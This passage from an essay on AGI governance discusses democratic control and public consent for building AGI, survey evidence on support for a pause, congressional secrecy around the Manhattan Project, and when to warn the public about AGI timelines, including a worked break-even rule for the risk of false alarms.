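Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alex Pascal, a former adviser in the Biden White House, want much more than disclosure. In *AGI and Democracy* (2024), they define AGI as a computer system that can perform any human cognitive function at least as well as the median human. They argue that a few people at a few companies are choosing to build it, and that the choice belongs to everyone it will affect. Most public debate had been about rules to make AI development less harmful, but Lazar and Pascal think the public should first decide whether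 to build AGI at all. They point to human cloning as evidence that societies can slow or stop a technology if they choose to.

Some companies had already asked the public for advice. Lazar and Pascal welcome this, but warn that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control". A company that invites input still decides which questions to ask. They expect investors who have put in tens of billions of dollars to win when their interests conflict with the public's, whatever the company's legal structure. They therefore propose deep democratic oversight and a well-funded public alternative to the private laboratories.

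*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) divides the range from input to control into levels. These levels might apply to a company deciding whether to let its AI design its own successor.

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company decides alone. |
| 1 | The company asks a representative panel of citizens for advice and does as it likes with it. |
| 2 | The panel writes a decision, which stands unless the company vetoes it by a procedure set in advance. |
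| 3 | The panel's decision is binding. |
| 4 | The company commits in advance to hold a binding panel whenever a model passes a certain test. |
| 5 | A democratic system also controls when panels meet and how they work. |

In 2023 Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to suggest and rate principles for an AI model to follow. The company trained a research model on the resulting principles and later used one of them to train a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues say this is arguably an example of level 1. Reading about a company's plans in a newspaper, or criticising its safety case online, is still level 0. Disclosure alone therefore doesn't give citizens what Lazar and Pascal think they deserve.

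Lazar and Pascal would still worry about AGI if the public voted for it and developers made it perfectly obedient. A system better than most people at every cognitive task would probably be better at governing too. People would be tempted to let it enforce rules, then write them, and finally decide what society should aim for. Citizens would then no longer be governing themselves, even though nobody had seized power. So citizens need to know what developers expect people to do once machines do everything better, as well as when AGI may arrive and what dangers it poses.

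Masley has a good objection to the idea that AI needs majority approval. In a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, a public vote on every new building might mean nobody can ever build a mosque. About a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily, and Masley thinks a product that half the country hates and a quarter likes should still be allowed. This seems right about chatbots. But AGI, unlike a mosque, might endanger other people, and Masley accepts that people may democratically demand unusual measures against AI's gravest risks. The case for a public veto therefore depends on AGI's danger rather than its unpopularity.

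### "Strong public buy-in"

In the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which the Future of Life Institute published in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the signatories ask for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the ban would therefore remain until the public supported development.

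The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted over 50,000 signatories soon after the launch, including five Nobel laureates and prominent figures from the left and right. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) puts the number at over 133,000.

The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 64% thought that superhuman AI should wait until developers could make it safe and controllable, or should never exist, including 30% who said never. Only 16% wanted developers to continue through normal business processes or as fast as possible. The institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), highlights the 5% in this group who wanted development as fast as possible.

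Before answering, respondents read a description of superhuman AI that covered its enormous benefits, its extreme risks, and the fact that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. This could have influenced their answers, since most people probably hadn't thought much about superhuman AI before. But Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) used a shorter question and got a similar result. About 67% favoured pausing work on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place, and 16% were opposed.

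The options respondents are given matter more. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. Asked to choose, voters preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. So a campaigner could honestly report that 82%, 63% or 21% of voters want to hold back more powerful AI. These answers are compatible, since someone can want next year's models to meet strict standards and superintelligence to wait, but "Americans want a ban" is too simple a summary of them.

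People also want things that may conflict. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 American adults how important it was to oversee the most capable AI systems, and 78% rated it at least 6 out of 10. But 72% gave American leadership in AI a similar rating. So at least half the respondents must have wanted both, and the ratings don't show which they would give up if they had to choose. When the researchers asked whom people would trust most to manage such systems, the most common answer was "none of the above".

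It isn't clear whether informing people would increase their support for building superintelligence. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 79% of those who knew most about what AI can already do thought the possibility of human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who knew least. But 46% of people who described their knowledge of AI as advanced or expert supported unrestricted development, more than most other groups. The groups also differ in age and education, so neither comparison shows what would happen if everyone learned more.

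The signatories' statement doesn't explain how to measure buy-in. The measure could be a poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature, and "strong" could mean 60% or 90%. The statement also doesn't say whose approval counts. All these polls were of Americans, but superintelligence built in California would affect people in Kenya just as much. Still, all the surveys indicate that the condition isn't met at present, and people can't give buy-in of any kind to a project they haven't heard about.

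### How Congress paid for the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, is a good test of these ideas because its secrecy was extreme. The US government's first spending on the subject was $6,000 for experiments with uranium in February 1940, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. President Roosevelt learned about the prospects for a bomb in October 1941 and told his science adviser, Vannevar Bush, to investigate as quickly as possible.

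At first officials funded the Manhattan Project with money that Congress had approved for other purposes, such as the work of the Army Corps of Engineers. By 1944 they needed more. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the journalist Catie Edmondson describes how Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and other officials briefed a few congressional leaders and asked them to hide the money and discourage questions. One senator was phoned an hour before the meeting and told not to let even his staff know where he was going. Congress then approved $800 million under the heading "expediting production". Seven or eight of its 531 members knew what it was for. Edmondson searched the records of the floor debates and found nobody asking about it.

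But 120,000 people worked on the project, and some of them talked to their representatives about waste and expensive housing. Stimson persuaded Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee investigating military spending, to leave the project alone. In February 1945, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* described a "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress. By then the project had cost $1.2 billion. Representative Albert Engel, who sat on the subcommittee responsible for the army's budget, threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more.

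Patterson met Engel and two colleagues and told them that he did not know what the project was. He recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for the time being. He had to decide quickly because the House was about to debate the money. Engel and a few others eventually got permission to visit the factory site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Truman learned the full story only after Roosevelt's death made him president that April.

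Officials had feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) says that an intelligence mission dispelled this fear in 1944, and that the Germans had made little progress. The project's original justification had therefore disappeared while Congress was still paying for it, and hardly anyone in Congress knew enough to ask whether it should continue. (Officials had another reason by then, which was to end the war with Japan.)

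In June 1945, a committee of scientists working on the atomic bomb project in Chicago, led by James Franck, sent the government the Franck Report. They described themselves as a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger unknown to the rest of humanity. They expected other countries to build bombs within a few years whatever the United States kept secret, and wanted an international agreement to prevent a nuclear arms race. So they urged the government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning, but to demonstrate it first in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of many nations. The government could then consider public opinion before deciding whether to use the bomb. A panel of senior scientists advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. The public learned about the bomb on 6 August, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima.

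Soviet spies obtained a secret British study of the bomb in 1941, and by June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. When Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to Stalin that July, Stalin showed little surprise. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in 1949, closely copied the American design. So Soviet intelligence knew far more about the American bomb project than almost all of Congress did, which is the comparison Kokotajlo draws with AGI. These leaks don't show that the secrecy was useless, because publishing everything would have saved the Soviet Union the trouble of spying and might have helped Germany too.

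The project did badly by Thompson's standard. Secrecy may well have been necessary, but officials also hid the decision to keep the project secret. Congress could have openly created a fund for secret weapons and chosen a committee to supervise it. Germany would have learned almost nothing from this. Patterson himself suggested letting congressional leaders pick two senators and two representatives to inspect the main sites.

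The writer Gabriel Schoenfeld defends the secrecy, arguing that survival is a democracy's most fundamental business. The philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska discusses his argument in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026). She distinguishes between justifying an action and vindicating it. An action is justified by reasons that people could have given in advance, and it is vindicated if afterwards nobody has reason, all things considered, to regret it. Vindication doesn't make the action right. It also comes too late to guide anyone, and people can't regret or endorse an action they never find out about.

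Unlike the Manhattan Project, AI companies announce what they are trying to do. Lazar and Pascal stress that the leading companies have an explicit mission to build AGI. The companies do conceal how far they have got, how they did it and what went wrong. These secrets are shallower than those of 1944, when voters didn't know the project existed, but there is no world war to excuse them. Voters had also elected Roosevelt, who was in charge of the Manhattan Project, whereas they haven't elected the chief executives of AI companies.

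### Is it enough to tell representatives?

One could still argue that companies need only brief elected representatives, who make most decisions on citizens' behalf. Representatives can also hear details that would be dangerous to publish. But in 1944 the officials who wanted money for the atomic bomb chose which representatives to tell, and those representatives helped keep the project secret from the rest of Congress. Voters couldn't reward or punish them for it. Confidential briefings are much easier to defend if the legislature chooses who attends, the public knows they take place, and members can say in general terms whether they are satisfied.

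Voters who can't evaluate a forecast of AGI can still decide how much risk is acceptable and whom to trust. Many people can't judge these forecasts, and experts disagree about them too. In *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, Rahul Sagar argues that citizens must have a right to information for elections to work as a check on officials, and that how well they use it is a separate question. Rost cites a related argument by the philosopher David Estlund, that knowing more than other people doesn't give you the right to be their boss.

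The public's own forecasts haven't been obviously foolish, either. In a survey reported by Zhang (2019), Americans gave a 54% chance of high-level machine intelligence within ten years. The Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that in a pilot for the same study, the public's forecasts were earlier than those of AI experts. Many experts now expect it much sooner than they did then. Respondents may have been guessing, but it would have been odd to keep short timelines from them on the grounds that they couldn't handle the idea.

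A harder objection to answer is that information without power doesn't make a decision legitimate. If a company tells everyone that it is about to build superintelligence, but nobody can stop it, the public still hasn't consented. Disclosure could even make matters worse if the company later claims that people knew and didn't object. However, citizens who know can at least protest, organise, sue and vote for someone who promises to act. Whether that gives them real influence depends on whether governments can control the companies, which disclosure can't guarantee.

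Finally, some secrets protect the public. Nobody has a right to information that would let criminals steal a dangerous model, so citizens can't have a claim to be told everything whatever the consequences. A natural compromise is to give people a right to know unless telling them would cause serious enough harm. Mokrosinska warns that governments tend to accept less serious harms as grounds for secrecy each time a new threat appears. For example, the British government repeatedly used a veto meant for exceptional cases to withhold Cabinet minutes, and the official responsible for freedom of information eventually complained that such cases would always count as exceptional.

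One way to limit secrecy is to agree on the exceptions in advance, have outsiders check them, and publish the secrets after a fixed time. Delayed publication worked tolerably well for the atomic bomb, since Congress could still debate in 1946 who should control nuclear weapons, and it put civilians in charge. With AGI, even a year's delay might mean that citizens learn about a decision only when nobody can reverse it.

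## Is a warning worth giving if it may be wrong or may speed things up?

Citizens may be entitled to hear that AGI could be near, but if it then doesn't arrive, they may ignore the next warning, which could be correct. A warning could also speed up the race to build AGI, so anyone deciding whether to give one has to consider both risks.

### Crying wolf

In 2023, AI risk became a respectable subject within a few months. Famous scientists and chief executives signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and political leaders promised to look into it. One member of the field was pleased but worried that the campaign had succeeded too early, because they thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps more than twenty or thirty.

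If so, by 2028 the public would have seen AI's benefits and its everyday harms but nothing close to extinction, and the furore of 2023 would look rather silly. Politicians who had staked their reputations on the warnings would be embarrassed. People might remember the episode as a failed prophecy, as many remember *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book about the exhaustion of natural resources. Yet the most dangerous period might be only beginning, and the leaders whose help mattered most would have learned to ignore such warnings.

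This caution came with advice on how to give the warning. Campaigners should admit that nobody knew the date and that AGI was quite likely more than a decade off, but insist on starting work anyway, because AGI might come sooner and the work would take a long time. They should also avoid quarrelling with people who study the harms of existing AI, who would probably look right in five years and already wanted many of the same policies, such as outside testing and legal liability.

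Readers disagreed about how likely the backlash was. One expected that even if AGI were still decades off in 2033, AI would be so impressive by then that hardly anyone would accuse the campaigners of crying wolf. The author thought that was plausible or even likely. Another thought impressive products would make a backlash more likely, because people would enjoy using AI, notice that it hadn't hurt them, and conclude that doomsayers had slowed down something wonderful.

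So far, events have supported the more optimistic reader. Many AGI forecasts have moved to earlier dates since 2023, and the hacking incidents of 2026 made legislators more worried. But the objection is about what happens if AGI takes more than ten years, so nobody can test it properly until 2033 or later.

The damage from a false alarm also depends on its wording. Giving a probability seems better than saying flatly that AGI is near, since a missed date counts heavily against a flat prediction but hardly at all against a 30% chance. Some advocates would still make the flat claim, because listeners drop the word "probably" anyway and it is safer for them to overestimate the chance than underestimate it. Others reply that the listeners who can tell a probability from a prediction are often the ones who most need convincing, and that overconfidence puts them off.

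People can also underestimate how fast AI will progress. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* from If Anyone Builds It gives the example of superforecasters, people who consistently win forecasting tournaments. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it won one in July of that year. An official who relied on them would have been unprepared, but would probably have suffered less than one who had raised a false alarm, since plenty of colleagues would have made the same mistake. This gives officials a reason to wait too long before warning anyone.

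### When long timelines became short

In April 2025, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, published an essay that partly answers the worry about false alarms. She recalls that before ChatGPT, people with short timelines thought extremely advanced AI might arrive within ten or twenty years and wanted to start preparing. People with long timelines saw no evidence that it would come within, say, thirty years, and thought preparation was a waste of time. In 2016, one writer needed 8,500 words to defend the claim that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

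Toner (2025) pointed out in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* that industry leaders and many traditional sceptics were by then predicting advanced AI in about three to twenty years. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives Ege Erdil as a good example of someone with long timelines, and his median date for the full automation of remote work was 2045. A government might easily need twenty years to get better ways to measure AI's abilities, independent checks on developers and international agreement about safety, so even a sceptic with timelines as long as Erdil's has reason to begin now.

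Some readers thought Toner had described the views of only a small group. One said a room of computational physicists had recently laughed when asked whether AI could soon replace them, and answered "not in our lifetimes". Another cited a survey in which 76% of AI researchers did not believe current approaches would achieve AGI. The survey is weaker evidence for long timelines than it appears, because a researcher can doubt current approaches and still expect somebody to find a better one within a decade. But these readers were right that many well-informed people still had long timelines, or no timeline at all.

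Toner's argument shows that preparing for AGI is worthwhile across a wide range of arrival dates, but an official who announces a specific date can still be discredited if it's wrong. If a minister starts preparing in 2025 and AGI arrives in 2040, the time will have been well spent. But if the minister also told voters to expect AGI in 2027, they will have been ridiculed for years by then.

### Von der Leyen's forecast

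Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, gave such a date on 20 May 2025. She had been one of the first leaders to take the warnings of 2023 seriously, and repeated the statement about extinction in a speech that year. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), she said that the European Union had committed 90% of its current budget from the start, and that less than 4% was flexible enough to meet surprises. She gave AI as an example of a surprise. When the EU negotiated that budget, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

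She was using AI to argue that the EU should keep more money in reserve because nobody can predict technology several years ahead. That argument didn't need a date. She could have said that forecasts had moved earlier by decades and that experts still disagreed, which would have supported flexibility at least as well.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission for the evidence. L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025) reports that the answer took about three months. The Commission referred to professional knowledge and scientific literature, and named four experts. One was Yoshua Bengio, and the other three were chief executives who profit from high expectations of AI: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes AI chips.

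On 10 November, 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). More than 200 had signed within days. In an extract of their letter in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), the scientists say the claim is unscientific and call the executives' views "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". The extract names the three executives as von der Leyen's sources but leaves out Bengio, who doesn't fit that description.

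Including Bengio wouldn't have justified the sentence, though. His 2023 estimate to the US Senate ranged from a few years to two decades, which is far from a prediction of next year. Even Amodei had been more careful, writing early in 2025 that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses would arrive "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030". To "approach human reasoning" is a much lower bar than that, but the Commission still had no good grounds for presenting it as its settled expectation for 2026.

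The Commission defended von der Leyen's May speech by weakening its claim. A spokesperson told RTÉ (*Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*) that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year, only observing that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, and that responsible planning meant "preparing for different scenarios". That is a sensible policy, and von der Leyen would have avoided most of the criticism if she had stated it in May.

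By the end of 2026, the forecast looked much better than the evidence originally given for it. In September, AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so in mathematics at least, AI had more than approached human reasoning. This doesn't refute the scientists' complaint that the Commission relied on interested parties without checking, but officials who had dismissed the forecast because of who made it would have been badly mistaken.

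The episode also shows how a company's forecast can become an official one. An executive gives a range of dates and says "possibly". A speechwriter shortens this to one date and changes the speaker to "we". Others then quote the speech as a sign of what governments believe, and a reader who sees the forecast in several places may mistake the repetitions for independent opinions. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) opens with von der Leyen's remark and a Commission plan in which the next generation of models is expected to be a leap towards AGI. The paper reasonably cites both as evidence that the assumption is spreading, but a hurried reader could take them as evidence that it is true.

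Negele and colleagues reviewed about 300 sources, including expert surveys, forecasting models and trends in computing power, data and algorithms, and concluded that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or perhaps earlier. They recommended that von der Leyen commission a report on preparing for it. A review like this would have given her a better basis for the speech than three chief executives did, and supported nearly the same conclusion about the budget.

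Critics of AI hype think that talk of AGI distorts policy whether or not AGI is near. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) argue that Europeans are paying for executives' speculation. They point to a €7 million AI tool for Commission staff and to plans to triple data centre capacity, though data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) adds that once officials assume AGI will exist, they fit every other policy around it. The executives do have a motive to exaggerate, but people with such a motive are sometimes right. Officials can discount what executives say and still examine test results or consult forecasters who have nothing to sell. The spending isn't clear evidence of AGI hype, since a government that expected only better chatbots might also buy an AI tool and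 want more data centres. And as Negele and colleagues note, a financial bubble could burst even if AGI is near, just as the internet changed society after the dotcom crash.

Von der Leyen kept talking about AI after the scientists' letter. According to ICTbusiness' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*, she told the G7 summit in June 2026 that AI was the most important technology of our time and was developing exponentially, though this time she gave no date.

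### Preparing without a date

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who expect AI to change society gradually, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, because those estimates have no solid foundation. A car insurer has records of millions of past accidents, and a poker player knows which cards are in the deck. AI forecasters have nothing comparable, and their estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. The downsides of each policy are just as uncertain, so multiplying them by the probabilities doesn't help much.

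Narayanan and Kapoor argue that compromising between the two sides doesn't help either. Containing a superintelligence might require a few closely watched organisations to control all the most powerful AI. But if the real dangers come from people misusing ordinary AI, that arrangement concentrates power and gives attackers a single point of failure. So Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would still be helpful, or at least harmless, if the beliefs behind them were wrong.

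Narayanan and Kapoor call their approach resilience, which means preparing society to cope with shocks nobody predicted. Much of it strengthens things that matter anyway, such as a free press and a fair labour market. Governments would also hire technical experts, fund research on risks, require transparency from developers, and improve the public's understanding of AI. They would set up early warning systems, collect reports of AI failures, protect whistleblowers, and help software companies use AI to find their own security flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody would regret these measures, whatever happens to AI.

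They are less sure about promoting open models and spreading authority among many regulators. Both would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course. But some of these steps are irreversible, since nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. So in practice, even this approach requires a view about how likely superintelligence is.

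Narayanan and Kapoor later warned against the "false comfort of prediction" in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. The AI Futures Project disagrees with them about how much time resilience will have to work. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its forecasters expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and then to become capable of things Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't do. Societies adapt to most technologies by making mistakes and correcting them. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a year, there might be no time for that.

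Despite this, people from the two camps published *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), a list of policies they agree on. They want to keep AI from autonomously controlling critical systems, make developers more transparent, and have independent auditors check those developers. They also want governments to be able to track AI's progress, and they oppose letting AI systems improve themselves unmonitored. This is good evidence that officials can justify a fair amount of preparation without settling when AGI will come.

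The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness*, written for European governments, tested policies against five futures. Progress might level off, a few companies might dominate, the United States and China might race, governments might cooperate after a serious incident, or AI might automate its own development. Evaluators began with more than forty policies and kept the twenty that seemed to do well in all five. The most urgent included hiring AI experts for close to what industry pays, using AI to defend critical infrastructure against hackers, and funding basic safety research.

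The test relies on the evaluators' judgment, and a policy that is useful in every future can still make a dangerous future more likely. The urgent list also includes special zones where companies could quickly get permits for computing centres. Like Roose's modernised energy supply, these zones could speed up AI development.

Preparations tend to be worthwhile under both short and long timelines if they are useful for existing AI, or if they take years to set up but cost little to keep ready. Defences against hackers are useful now, and a legal power to shut down a dangerous data centre costs almost nothing until somebody needs it. The value of other measures depends more on the timeline. A two-year halt to training the largest models could be extremely valuable if AGI is three years away, but would mainly delay useful products if AGI is thirty years away. A school reform that takes fifteen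 years to affect the workforce is worthwhile only if AGI is at least that far away.

Officials can also tie a measure to an event instead of a year. Toner (2025), in her newsletter *Rising Tide*, recommends making the most of "adaptation buffers", the period between a capability first appearing in a leading model and its becoming cheap and widespread. If a government has already decided what to do when an AI can, say, help an amateur make a pathogen, it doesn't need to know when that will happen, but it does need someone to report it promptly when it does. This sort of preparation therefore relies more on disclosure of capabilities than on forecasts.

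A commenter on *Broad Timelines* would still concentrate on short timelines, arguing that worlds where AGI comes soon are riskier, more neglected, and easier to plan for because less will have changed. That may be good advice for one researcher choosing a project, since other researchers can cover the other possibilities, but a government is responsible for all of them. Toby Ord told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that governments should hedge against AI arriving early while also building institutions and treaties that may take many years. He also thinks that even a superintelligence might need from six months to twenty years to match senior staff, depending on the job. If so, an employment ministry may have much longer to prepare than a security agency, and both need more than a single date for AGI.

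### An illustrative break-even rule

Measures that need no date reduce the cost of a false alarm but don't eliminate it, and a warning may also speed up the race. A simple rule shows how these considerations fit together. It says to warn if

p(vL − ha) > (1 − p)f.

Here *p* is the chance that AGI comes soon. The warning gives officials *L* months of lead time, net of any they lose because AGI arrives earlier, and *v* is the risk they remove in each of those months. The warning also brings AGI forward by *a* months, and *h* is the risk that each of those months adds. The harm from a false alarm is *f*. Risk is in percentage points of the chance of a catastrophe.

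Suppose, using invented numbers, that p = 0.3, L = 24, v = 0.1, a = 3 and h = 0.4. If AGI comes soon, the extra lead time removes 24 × 0.1 = 2.4 points of risk and the faster race adds 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 points, so the warning reduces risk by 1.2 points overall. With a 30% chance that AGI comes soon, the expected benefit is 0.36 points. With a 70% chance of a false alarm, warning is worthwhile if f, the harm from a false alarm, is below 0.36/0.7, or about 0.51 points. If false alarms did no harm, warning would be worthwhile until a reached six months, when the added risk would equal the risk removed.

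The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Warning is worthwhile if f is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.51 |
| p falls to 0.1 | 0.13 |
| p rises to 0.5 | 1.20 |
| L falls to 12 months | 0 |
| v falls to 0.05 | 0 |
| h rises to 0.8 | 0 |
| a rises to 5 months | 0.17 |
| a rises to 9 months | −0.51 |
| a falls to −4 months (the warning delays AGI) | 1.71 |

Lowering p weakens the case for warning, but only changes to the other numbers can make a warning harmful when AGI is near. If officials waste half the extra time, v falls to 0.05 and the whole benefit disappears. This is a realistic worry because most governments did little after hearing about AGI. Where the table shows a negative figure, warning is worthwhile only if a false alarm would do some good. A false alarm might, for example, lead a government to fix security flaws that ordinary criminals would otherwise have exploited.

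The number that people most often leave vague is f. One way to estimate it is to suppose that if AGI doesn't come soon it will come later, when another warning would be worth just as much as this one. Suppose that after a false alarm, officials are less likely to heed that later warning by a proportion q. Then f = q(vL − ha), and as long as a heeded warning does more good than harm, the rule reduces to

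q < p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.3, the limit is about 43%. So it is better to warn officials now if one false alarm would make them 20% less likely to listen next time, but better to wait if they would never listen again. At p = 0.1 the limit falls to 11%, and once p is above 0.5, warning now is worthwhile even if a false alarm would leave the speaker with no credibility. This version leaves out politicians' embarrassment and any money they waste, but it covers the main fear of 2023, that leaders would stop listening just before the danger became real.

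A more careful warning may do better even if fewer people act on it. Suppose a confident prediction gains 24 months, and f is 0.3 because the prediction would look foolish if wrong. With the other numbers unchanged, its expected net benefit is 0.36 − 0.21 = 0.15 points. A warning that gives probabilities might gain only 18 months, but it might also speed up the race by only two months and have an f of 0.1. Its expected net benefit would then be 0.30 − 0.07 = 0.23 points.

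L usually shrinks while we wait for p to rise. Suppose p has risen from 0.3 to 0.6 but a warning can now gain only 14 months. With a still at 3, warning is worthwhile only if f is below 0.3, so the case is weaker even though AGI is much more likely to come soon. The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review for governments, calls the general problem an evidence dilemma. Acting early may lock in policies that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. According to the law firm Wiggin, the report says it is plausible that progress could slow, continue or accelerate dramatically before 2030. But waiting can also reduce a. If everyone is already racing by then and a warning brings AGI forward by only one month, the limit on f rises to 1.5.

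Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the whole exercise, and they are right that nobody can measure v or h. People can't use the rule to decide whether to warn, but they can use it to find where they disagree. Two people who both put p at 0.3 may disagree about warning because one thinks legislators would waste the time, and they could argue about legislators instead of AGI. Someone who refuses to do the calculation still has to choose between speaking and keeping quiet, and either choice implies a view about the numbers.

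### Where legitimacy enters

So far the rule counts only catastrophic risk, so it treats citizens as people to protect rather than people with a say. One way to include legitimacy is to add a weight, g, to the left-hand side:

p(vL − ha) + g > (1 − p)f.

People have a claim to know about a serious chance of AGI whether or not it then arrives, so the weight g isn't multiplied by p. It represents how much extra risk the speaker would accept to inform them. Suppose g = 0.2 and f = 0.7, with the other numbers as in the original example. The left-hand side is then 0.56 and the right-hand side is 0.49, so the warning is worth giving, though it wouldn't be without g. If false alarms did no harm, a weight of 0.2 would also raise the tolerable acceleration from six months to about 7.7 months.

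Someone who believes in a right to know may find this too weak, because a large enough benefit from secrecy can always outweigh g. Suppose a company could brief officials in confidence, gaining the same 24 months with only one month of acceleration and an f of 0.1. The briefing's expected net benefit is 0.60 − 0.07 = 0.53 points. A public warning with an f of 0.3 is worth 0.15, or 0.35 after adding g, so the company would choose the secret briefing.

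If legitimacy is a constraint instead, the company must first rule out any option that keeps the public ignorant, and then choose the best of the rest. It would tell the public that AGI may be near, and could still give officials the sensitive details in private. The constraint needs an exception for information that would do very serious harm, but a modest increase in expected risk wouldn't qualify. A constraint suits companies and governments, while treating legitimacy as a weight seems more reasonable for an academic who only makes forecasts.

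Legitimacy also limits what governments may do with a warning. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they think many claims about superintelligence are of this kind. One can dispute this, since governments often restrict dangerous activities before everyone agrees about the danger. But telling people about a forecast doesn't restrict anyone's freedom, and they can still reject it. A government that wants to ban something because of the forecast has to give the public better reasons than the word of an expert or a chief executive.
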